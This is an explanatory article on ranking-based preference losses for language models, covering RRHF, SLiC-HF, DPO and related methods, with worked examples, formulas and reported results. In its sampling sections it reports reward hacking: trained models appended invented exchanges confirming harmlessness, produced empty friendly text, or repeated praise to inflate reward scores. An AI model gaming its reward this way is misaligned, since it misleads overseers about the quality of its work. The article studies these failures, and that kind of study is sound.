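# Ranking-based preference losses for language models: combining rank, margin and supervised terms

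## The three terms and the preference learning they extend

A ranking-based preference loss is a training objective that teaches a language model which responses to a prompt are better than others. People or another model first rank the responses from best to worst. Training then makes the better responses more probable than the worse ones. The best-known method is RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Its loss adds a rank term, which penalises the model when a worse response scores above a better one, to a supervised term, which trains the model to reproduce the best response. RRHF dropped the margin used by its predecessor, which was a minimum amount by which the better response had to outscore the worse one.

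### How a language model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. In the notation of Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey of the field, the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the model under training) gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

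$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product of fifty token probabilities is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response. Each extra token adds a negative number, which puts long responses at a disadvantage, so many methods divide the sum by the number of tokens.

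In this example, one prompt has four candidate responses, A, B, C and D, ordered from best to worst. The rewards below are quality ratings from a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences.

| Candidate | Reward | Length (tokens) | Average log-probability per token | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 50 | −1.2 | −60 |
| B | 1.0 | 40 | −0.9 | −36 |
| C | 0.5 | 60 | −1.5 | −90 |
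| D | −1.0 | 20 | −1.0 | −20 |

An average of −1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.30, and B's −0.9 to about 0.41. The policy currently ranks both B and D above A by this measure, although A is the best of the four and D the worst. The ranking by totals is even worse, with D far ahead of the others, largely because it is short.

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

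The oldest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model a prompt with a good response and trains it to predict that response token by token. The loss, called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the response's total log-probability with the sign reversed, which is 60 for candidate A. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss usually covers only the response's tokens, because the model doesn't need to learn to write the user's questions.

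SFT on A raises the probability of A but provides no training signal about how to rank B, C and D, so the order among them can stay wrong. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how well BART, a pretrained summarisation model, ranks its own outputs. They had BART write candidate summaries of news articles, and picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability in 54.80% of cases, not much above chance.

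Comparisons supply the missing information, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an excellent one. A reward model learns from such judgements. The usual construction takes a language model that has already gone through SFT and adds a small layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

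$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the human judge preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the rewards in the table, A beats B with probability 0.73 and beats D with probability 0.95. If the judge chose A in both pairs, the loss is 0.31 on the first and 0.05 on the second, so training concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Adding the same constant to all four rewards would not change these probabilities or losses.

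### PPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to earn high rewards. The paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made the approach standard, and its optimiser was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes a fresh response, the reward model rates it, and a further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect. The difference between actual and expected reward, the advantage, determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens just written. PPO clips these updates to keep each step small. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions, holds the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

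$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

PPO works well but is resource-intensive. Yuan and colleagues count four models in PPO training (policy, value, reward and reference), compared with one or two for RRHF. PPO also has many more settings to tune.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned around, this expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model takes the difference of two rewards for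 one prompt, so that quantity cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO thus scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed since training began, whereas RRHF uses the log-probability itself. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so DPO's loss is 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) on every pair, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly. Suppose that, in the example, training raises A's total from −60 to −55 and lowers D's from −20 to −21. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls to 0.44, but D is still more probable than A, both in total and per token, so RRHF's rank term would still penalise the pair.

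### The combined loss

Stated in words, a loss with all three ingredients does the following. For every pair of candidates it adds a penalty if the better one fails to outscore the worse one by the required margin. It then adds a weighted penalty for giving a chosen response, usually the best, a low probability. As a formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \succ j} \phi\big(m_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

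The sum on the left is the rank term. It runs over pairs in which candidate $i$ ranks above candidate $j$. The score gap is $s_i - s_j$, and $m_{ij}$ is the margin, which is zero in methods without one. The function $\phi$ converts the gap's shortfall from the margin into a penalty. With the hinge loss, $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$, the penalty is zero once the gap reaches the margin. With the logistic form, $\phi(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, the penalty keeps decreasing as the gap widens, even past the margin. The term on the right is the supervised term for the chosen response $y^*$, weighted by $\lambda$.

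Several of the losses above are special cases. The Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic form with no margin, no supervised term and a reward model's outputs as scores. Replacing those outputs with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives DPO. RRHF uses the hinge form with average log-probabilities as scores, a margin of zero and $\lambda = 1$. Other methods replace the sum over pairs with the Plackett-Luce model's probability for the entire ordering.

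The rank term depends only on the gaps between scores. If the scores of all four candidates fell by 5, the rank term would not change, even though the policy would be much less likely to write any of them. The supervised term would change, because it depends on the probability of one response. Liu and colleagues included it for this kind of reason. A summariser they fine-tuned on the rank term alone could still rate summaries but was no longer usable for writing them.

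### From summarisation to preferences

Liu and colleagues developed BRIO to address BART's near-random ordering of candidate summaries. They ranked each article's candidates by ROUGE and trained the model with a hinge rank term, whose margin grew with the distance in rank, plus cross-entropy on the human-written summary. On the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, the share of best-and-worst pairs in the right order rose from 54.80% to 79.63%, and the ROUGE-1 score of the model's own summaries rose from 44.29 to 47.78. The ROUGE-1 gain needs some care in interpretation because they also used ROUGE to rank the training candidates.

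In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) reduced that risk with SLiC, a method that ranks candidates by their similarity to the reference text in the model's own internal representations. They also treated the parts of the loss as interchangeable, comparing four versions of the first term, including BRIO's, and two ways of keeping the model close to its starting point, cross-entropy and a KL penalty.

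In 2023, Yuan and colleagues brought human preferences into this line of work with RRHF, which replaced ROUGE with a reward model, removed the margin and accepted candidates from any source (the model itself, ChatGPT, human writers). They tested it on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues with Alpaca, a model of 7 billion parameters. RRHF matched PPO's average reward of −1.03, and reached −0.96 with a different way of sampling candidates. The same reward model had supplied the training ranks, so the human evaluation is better evidence. In that evaluation, RRHF performed on par with PPO, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses, while using much simpler machinery.

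The other 2023 method, SLiC-HF, kept both a margin and a weighted supervised term. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used it to summarize Reddit posts and compared a 770-million-parameter model with an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model. Raters preferred the SLiC-HF summaries in 66% of comparisons when the candidates had been ranked by a model trained to compare two summaries side by side. When an ordinary reward model had ranked them, raters preferred SLiC-HF in 56% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were somewhat longer, and after a correction for length, SLiC-HF and PPO performed about equally.

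DPO appeared in May 2023 and soon drew most of the attention. According to Lambert, no influential model used it until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 succeeded with a lower learning rate. Many variants followed through 2024. Two of them, SimPO and ORPO, drop the reference model and again compute scores from the policy alone, as RRHF did.

### Where these losses are in use

Direct preference losses are still regularly used in open post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from raw text. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 recipe, from late 2024, has three stages: SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and reinforcement learning on roughly ten thousand prompts. *OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark paper from October 2026, describes models trained in the same sequence, with DPO as the middle stage. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025,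 used preference pairs in which a large Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. The Tülu 3 recipe runs supervised and preference training one after the other, whereas RRHF adds the two losses into a single loss.

Lambert supplies code for DPO, SimPO, ORPO and another variant, IPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) has a full chapter on DPO, with an implementation in TRL, an open training library.

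Reinforcement learning has taken over most clearly in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, sets out the objective, which has the same KL penalty as RLHF, and describes a popular optimiser for it, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt from the policy and estimates their advantages from the group. It therefore does not need PPO's value model, and the automatic checker replaces the reward model. Removing two of PPO's four models weakens the original argument that RRHF saves computing resources.

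The training recipes of large reasoning models reflect this. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning, then SFT on filtered samples, then more reinforcement learning. Even its general preference tuning, which took place in that last stage, used reward models. More recent systems, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, train specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning and then distil them into one.

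The gap is narrower for ordinary preference data. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO and its variants, and he expects that advantage to last as laboratories invest in reinforcement learning. He still advises most practitioners to start with a direct loss on synthetic preference data because it is simple and performs well. These comparisons concern DPO-type losses, so they are indirect evidence about a loss with RRHF's mixture of terms. He also cautions that the choice of data usually matters more than small differences between algorithms, so the candidates and their ranking usually matter more than the exact loss.

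## Collecting and ranking the responses

The rank term can only compare the candidates in the training data, so the choice of candidates limits what the policy can learn. Researchers call responses on-policy if the model being trained generated them and off-policy if they came from elsewhere.

People still write some of the responses. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 preference pairs. An expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of them, while the rejected responses came from several models. The expert responses give the policy good text to imitate, but the policy could reduce its loss by learning to tell human style from model style without learning much about quality.

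Responses sampled from a model need to vary, since four near-identical responses leave little to rank. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial responses at each step and tends to produce similar texts. Diverse beam search penalises overlap between the responses. Top-p sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

### Sampling in RRHF

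Yuan and colleagues tested how much the source of the candidate responses matters. Each prompt in the Helpful and Harmless data comes with two responses, one that human judges preferred and one they rejected. The researchers added four samples from the starting model, drawn by diverse beam search in the runs below. They used three starting models: LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with that training; and Alpaca-sft, a version of Alpaca further fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses. The figures are average rewards, and higher (closer to zero) is better.

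| Starting model | Candidates for each prompt | Average candidate | Average best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Dataset pair only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Dataset pair and own samples | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca-sft | Dataset pair and own samples | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | Dataset pair and own samples | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca | Own samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
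| Alpaca, second round | Dataset pair and new samples | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round | Dataset pair and new samples | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Trained on only the dataset's two responses, all three models scored −1.31. This was lower than the −1.18 Alpaca had scored before any RRHF training. Adding its own samples raised Alpaca's score to −1.02, and training on those samples alone gave −1.08, so most of the benefit came from Alpaca's own samples.

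LLaMA gained nothing from the same procedure. Its samples were so poor that they rarely improved on the responses in the dataset. The best candidate for each prompt averaged −1.27 with the samples and −1.28 without them.

For the second and third rounds, Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses from the previous round's model. The reward rose to −0.96 and then to −0.94. Human judges compared the first-round and second-round models on 100 prompts, preferring the second-round response on 10 and calling the other 90 ties.

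### RRHF as a best-of-n learner

In most rows of the table, the trained model's reward is close to the average reward of the best candidates. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF is a "best-of-n learner". Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without training it. The model writes $n$ responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. In the running example, best-of-4 sampling would return A, with a reward of 2.0, while picking one of the four at random would give 0.63 on average. But the model has to write four responses for every question.

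RRHF samples and scores several candidate responses per prompt once, before training, and the trained model then writes a single response of roughly the same quality as the best candidate. Alpaca without RRHF training scored −0.97 with best-of-4 sampling, and the RRHF model scored −1.03 with one response per prompt. These results suggest that the quality of the best candidate roughly limits that of the trained model, so improving the model further would require better candidates.

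The match is looser in the later rounds. By the third, the best candidates averaged −0.65 and the trained model only −0.94. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how they measured the rewards. Their models had learned to append an invented exchange in which the human confirms that the answer was harmless, which raised the reward model's scores. They cut these exchanges from the test responses but not from the training candidates. When they left them in the test responses too, the two figures were close again. Some of the apparent improvement in the candidates therefore probably came from the added exchanges, and the gain of 0.02 from the third round is the safer measure of progress.

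### Sampling during training

Standard RRHF draws all its samples before training. Yuan and colleagues also tried an online variant, which drew candidates during training from a copy of the policy that was updated every 32 steps. The average reward was 0.34, far above every figure in the table, but they found that the output was friendly and meaningless, mostly thanks and offers of further help. The policy had learned to produce responses that the reward model overrated. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, was 63.78, compared with 14.75 for the standard version.

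They fixed this by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, as PPO does. The reward settled at −0.86, better than both PPO and standard RRHF, with a perplexity of 19.76. But this version loses much of the simplicity that was RRHF's appeal, because it needs a reference model and a penalty weight to tune. Online training also took about 30 hours, compared with four to six for standard training.

The problem doesn't always show up in perplexity. In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Online RRHF without the penalty reached a reward of 0.99 by putting the same sentence of praise into different reviews. Its perplexity was 32.1, the same as the offline version's, though the offline version's reward was less extreme.

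### Human pairs or ranked samples

SLiC-HF describes two ways to turn human judgements into training pairs. Zhao and colleagues had 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by earlier models. In the direct method, they trained the policy on those pairs unchanged. In the sample-and-rank method, the policy first wrote eight summaries of each post, and a second model, trained on the human comparisons, ranked them.

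They built two versions of that second model, both with 11 billion parameters. The reward model took one summary at a time and output the probability that it was good. The ranking model took two summaries and picked the better one. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model matched the human choice 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the ranking model did better because the human raters had also compared summaries side by side.

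A model that only compares pairs needs a procedure for longer lists, such as a knockout tournament. With four candidates, the ranking model might compare A with B and C with D, and then the two winners, A and C. Each comparison yields one training pair, so $m$ candidates give $m - 1$ pairs. RRHF would use all six pairs in the example. The tournament requires fewer comparisons but can miss important errors. Here, A is never compared with D, although the policy scores D, the worst candidate, above A.

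The ranking model compared the finished policies' summaries with human-written ones. It preferred the policy's summary in 86.21% of cases when it had ranked the candidates itself, 82.42% when the reward model had ranked them, and 82.92% for the direct route. This test favours the first policy, because the same model supplied the ranking and judged the result. The human evaluation against PPO also favoured that policy, which was the only one to win by a significant margin.

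The direct route looks almost as good on that measure, but its training was unstable. The summaries kept getting longer even though the loss fell as expected. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause was the training text, which other models had written. Although the direct route was meant to do without a ranking model, they used one to get a usable policy, choosing the checkpoint it scored highest. That checkpoint's summaries still averaged 41 words, compared with 27 for the human references.

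None of these rankers is very accurate. If 73% accuracy held for every pair, one or two of the six pairs in a four-candidate ranking would contradict the human verdict. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other in RRHF's evaluation, where two reviewers gave the same label (win, tie or loss) to only 57.7% of pairs, although they directly contradicted each other on about 16%.

General-purpose language models can also do the ranking. For a model named Wombat, Yuan and colleagues gathered five responses to each prompt, two from ChatGPT and one each from text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT then rated all five, including its own two, for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), the policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, writes four candidates, and three copies of Qwen3-8B score them separately for helpfulness, factuality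 and conciseness. Scoring conciseness explicitly is a sensible precaution because these methods tend to make responses longer.

### How many candidates

More candidates take more computing time, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of candidates. Four candidates give 6 pairs, eight give 28 and 64 give 2,016. RRHF also has to process all of a prompt's candidates together, so it uses more memory per prompt than PPO.

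The benefit of sampling more candidates depends on how the loss uses them. Zhao and colleagues raised the number of samples from 8 to 64, and the preference rate rose only from 86.21% to 86.41%. The 8-sample run used the human-written reference as the target of its supervised term, so a better top candidate could help only through the ranked pairs. RRHF also trains the model to imitate the best candidate, so it may gain more from a larger pool.

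Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, found a clearer benefit from longer rankings. Their method, PRO, trains on the whole ranking at once. They added up to three responses from other models to the dataset's original two, and longer rankings generally gave higher rewards. When all the added responses came from Alpaca, the first brought most of the gain, but when they came from ChatGPT, the reward kept rising with each addition. Variety also helped, as adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca.

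The comparison of lengths is flawed, however, because the weight of the supervised term also changed with length. Song and colleagues set this weight to $0.05(l-1)^2$, where $l$ is the length of the ranking, so it rose from 0.05 with two candidates to 0.8 with five. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating the best response more strongly.

Sampling more responses per prompt can worsen the results of DPO, which trains on pairs. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual method of sampling several responses, scoring them with a reward model and keeping only the highest and the lowest. It cites earlier findings that five samples are enough for significant gains. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four Llama and Mistral models with between 5 and 200 samples per prompt. Performance fluctuated or fell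 as the number of samples grew, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Which pairs to keep

Xiao and colleagues traced the decline to the rejected response. They drew 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: the highest and lowest by reward, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations either side of it. They then trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results came from a chosen response at or near the top and a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on that pairing won 48.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, after a correction for length. Training on the highest and lowest responses scored about three points lower. Pairs that were too close in reward did much worse, at 34.63% in one case.

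The highest-and-lowest pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 samples may be too easy to tell apart from a good one.

Their practical rule is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. With that rule, performance rose with the number of samples, up to a point. The worst of five only roughly approximates a response two standard deviations below the mean, since with normally distributed rewards it would average about 1.2 standard deviations below. In the running example, D lies 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so there is no reason to drop it, and the problem arises with large pools.

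Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put more weight on the other half of the pair. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, DPO's results changed little. When they improved the chosen responses, results improved consistently, even with the quality gap between the two held constant. Their explanation starts from the policy that minimises DPO's loss, which is proportional to

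$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, two of the factors cancel and the result is $\pi_w$ itself. The policy then learns to write like the chosen responses and no better. This is close to what Yuan and colleagues observed in RRHF, and RRHF's supervised term ought to strengthen the effect.

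A selection method can also keep several negatives. *AMPO* (2025) treats the highest-reward candidate as the only positive and selects a subset of the others as negatives, based on their rewards and how much the responses differ in meaning.

Which pairs are useful also depends on the model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence, or how much a training step on that pair would reduce the loss on held-out pairs. They divided 5,000 pairs by influence into three equal groups. Training on the low-influence group increased the held-out loss. Training on the high-influence group helped at first but then led to overfitting, while training on the middle group gave steady improvement.

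The selection method uses a substitute for exact influence, which took five minutes to compute for a model with a billion parameters instead of about ten hours. The method kept between 50% and 64% of the data, and training on that portion beat training on the full set. The gains held for SLiC, whose hinge loss is closer to RRHF's than DPO's is. With SLiC, Llama-3.1-8B beat its supervised starting point in 70.72% of comparisons after training on all the data, 79.51% with the selected pairs and 60.08% with the discarded ones. The selections overlapped only partly between models, so a dataset filtered for one model may not suit another.

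### Own samples or borrowed responses

A stronger model can supply better candidates than the policy could write. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA on the Helpful and Harmless data and scored its outputs with a different reward model from the one that ranked the candidates. PRO scored 55.35 with the dataset's two responses. Adding a third response from Alpaca raised this to 58.72, and adding one from ChatGPT instead raised it to 67.97, almost level with ChatGPT's own 68.48. RRHF scored 52.25, 55.39 and 63.12 in the same three settings. Changing the source of the third candidate made more difference than switching between the two methods.

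Adding a sample from the policy itself was less useful. It slightly lowered PRO's reward on the original and Alpaca-augmented data, and raised it only from 67.97 to 68.36 on the ChatGPT-augmented data. This fits RRHF's result for LLaMA, whose own samples were too weak to help.

The best source of responses can depend on whether the policy already follows instructions well. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that pairs written by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worked better for Mistral-Base than the model's own samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through instruction training, did better with their own samples. The proposed reason is distribution shift, meaning that the larger model's text differs too much from what the policy would write.

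*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, also supports using a model's own responses. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own output. When it trained on responses from aya-3B, its gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses and rules out their quality as the cause. That conclusion seems too strong for this comparison, since aya-3B is the smaller model.

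How much the source of the responses matters also depends on the task. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a model's own samples help mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and the source makes little difference for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The paper treats the two sources as complementary and recommends mixing them, which RRHF can do without any change to its loss. For a weak starting model, most of the responses should be borrowed at first, with the model's own samples added once some of them begin to rank near the top.

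## Writing the rank term over pairs of responses

Once the candidates have an order, the rank term compares it with the order of the policy's own scores, one pair at a time.

### The score and the sum

In Yuan and colleagues' notation, the score of candidate $y_i$, its average log-probability over $|y_i|$ tokens, is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The policy computes all the token probabilities in a single pass over the prompt and response. Software usually pads the shorter responses in a batch with dummy tokens, and the implementation notes in *InSPO* (2025) explain how to keep masked tokens out of both the sum and the count. Masking mistakes are easy to miss. If the code padded all four candidates in the example to C's length and divided each total by 60, D's score would rise from −1.0 to −0.33, and the ranking would match the ranking by totals.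 The end-of-response token also needs consistent treatment. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes it in the count whenever the loss scores it.

The rank term is then

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j),$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards, so $i$ is the worse candidate of each pair.

The four candidates make six pairs. B outscores A by 0.3 (−0.9 against −1.2), D outscores A by 0.2, and D outscores C by 0.5. The other three pairs, A–C, B–C and B–D, are in the right order, so they add nothing. The rank term is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0.

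### The gradient

For a violated pair, the penalty is $p_i - p_j$. Its derivative is +1 with respect to the worse candidate's score and −1 with respect to the better one's, however large the violation. For a pair in the right order, both derivatives are zero. Adding up the pairs gives a simple rule for any candidate $k$:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rank}}}{\partial p_k} = \#\{\text{better candidates that } k \text{ outscores}\} - \#\{\text{worse candidates that outscore } k\}.$$

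Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative. A gets an upward push of 2 because two worse candidates outscore it, and D gets a downward push of 2 because it outscores two better ones. C gets an upward push of 1 because D outscores it, and B gets a downward push of 1 because it outscores A. As a result, the second-best response, B, becomes less probable while the third-best, C, becomes more probable. B already outscores C and D, so those two pairs contribute nothing to offset its downward push.

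The pushes on the scores always sum to zero, because the rank term depends only on the gaps between scores.

Suppose training could adjust the four scores directly, in steps of 0.1 times the push. After one step, A and B would tie at −1.0, with C at −1.4 and D at −1.2. Only C and D would still be in the wrong order. A second step would bring them level at −1.3, and the loss would be zero. The policy would no longer prefer any worse response to a better one, but A would still be tied with B and C with D, and a margin rules out such ties.

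Real training adjusts the network's weights, which all the candidates share. If A and B have much of their wording in common, raising one's score tends to raise the other's. Each score is an average over the response's tokens, so the push on the score is divided among them. D's downward push of 2 comes to 0.1 for each of its 20 tokens, while A's upward push of 2 comes to 0.04 for each of its 50.

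### Using only the order of the rewards

RRHF uses the rewards only to order the candidates. If D's reward were −100 instead of −1.0, or if all four rewards were ten times larger, the rank term would be the same. Yuan and colleagues chose this because they considered comparisons easier to learn from than the absolute rewards that PPO uses. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the level and spread of its ratings may vary from one prompt to another. A loss based on order also offers some protection against this variation and prevents a single extreme rating from dominating an update.

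The drawback is that the loss treats near-ties and clear wins alike. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards in the example imply that A beats D with probability 0.95 but that B beats C with probability only 0.62. RRHF treats both outcomes as certain. If the reward model ranks B and C in the wrong order, the loss pushes the language model toward that order as strongly as it would for a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin.

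Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, restored some of this information by multiplying each pair's penalty by the difference between the two rewards, raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary RRHF. At $\alpha = 1$ the three violated pairs in the example get weights of 1.0 (A–B), 3.0 (A–D) and 1.5 (C–D), and the loss becomes 1.65. B still gets a downward push of 1, but the push on A grows to 4 and the push on D to 4.5, so the violated pairs with the largest reward differences dominate the update.

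They trained Alpaca on the Helpful and Harmless data with RRHF's own candidates. Weighting with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised the average reward from −0.724 to −0.658 under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. These scores came from the same reward model that had supplied the weights. A second reward model, not used in training, scored plain RRHF at −0.086 and the weighted version at −0.043, or −0.023 with $\alpha = 1$. On Reddit summaries, weighting raised the reward from −0.620 to 0.272 with greedy decoding but only from 0.847 to 0.860 with beam search. The size of a reward difference seems to contain useful information, but the evidence is too weak to make weighting an obvious default.

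### Averages or totals

Replacing the averages in the example with total log-probabilities (−60, −36, −90 and −20) raises the loss from 1.0 to 150. B outscores A by 24, and D outscores A by 40, B by 16 and C by 70. Much of the increase is only a change of scale, but the B–D violation is new. The averages had this pair in the right order, and the totals reverse it because D has half as many tokens as B.

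To match D's total of −20, B would need an average of −0.5 per token, which means raising its typical token probability from 0.41 to 0.61. C would need to go from 0.22 to 0.72. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) warns that this forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long responses and increases the risk of degenerate text. Pairs in which the better response is shorter have the opposite problem. A leads C by 30 in total, and if C's tokens were as probable as A's, A would still lead by 12. The loss would treat such a pair as settled even though the policy had learned nothing about quality.

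Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, measured the bias towards short responses by using a language model's probabilities to simulate a judge choosing between sentences. When the judge compared total log-probabilities, it preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens to those of 30 or more with a mean probability of 0.99. When it compared the average log-probability per token, the figure fell to 0.36. They then trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Judged by totals, this model still favoured the short sentences with a probability of 0.97, although it would almost never have generated one. Using averages reduced this to 0.05. Real judges, if anything, slightly prefer longer responses.

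Meng and colleagues tested length normalisation by removing it from SimPO, which applies a logistic loss with a margin to the same average log-probabilities as RRHF. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, added length normalisation to DPO and removed it from their own method, which combines several modifications of DPO. *AMoPO* (2025) reports the same kind of test on a method that balances several objectives without a reference model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length in every row except AMoPO's.

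| Method | Model | Averages (%) | Totals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Mistral-7B, base | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| SimPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.1 | 19.1 |
| AMoPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| AMoPO | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.9 | 50.3 |
| DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| RainbowPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.7 | 45.7 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO and AMoPO, which have no reference model, scored 10 to 18 points lower, while DPO and RainbowPO, which use one, scored 2 to 6 points lower. RRHF has no reference model either, so its drop would probably be closer to those of SimPO and AMoPO.

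Without length normalisation, SimPO scored only a few points above its starting models, which scored 8.4% and 17.1%, and its output was long and repetitive. Meng and colleagues measured the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data, and found 0.82 for this version and 0.34 for standard SimPO. Averaging therefore weakens the link between length and score but does not remove it.

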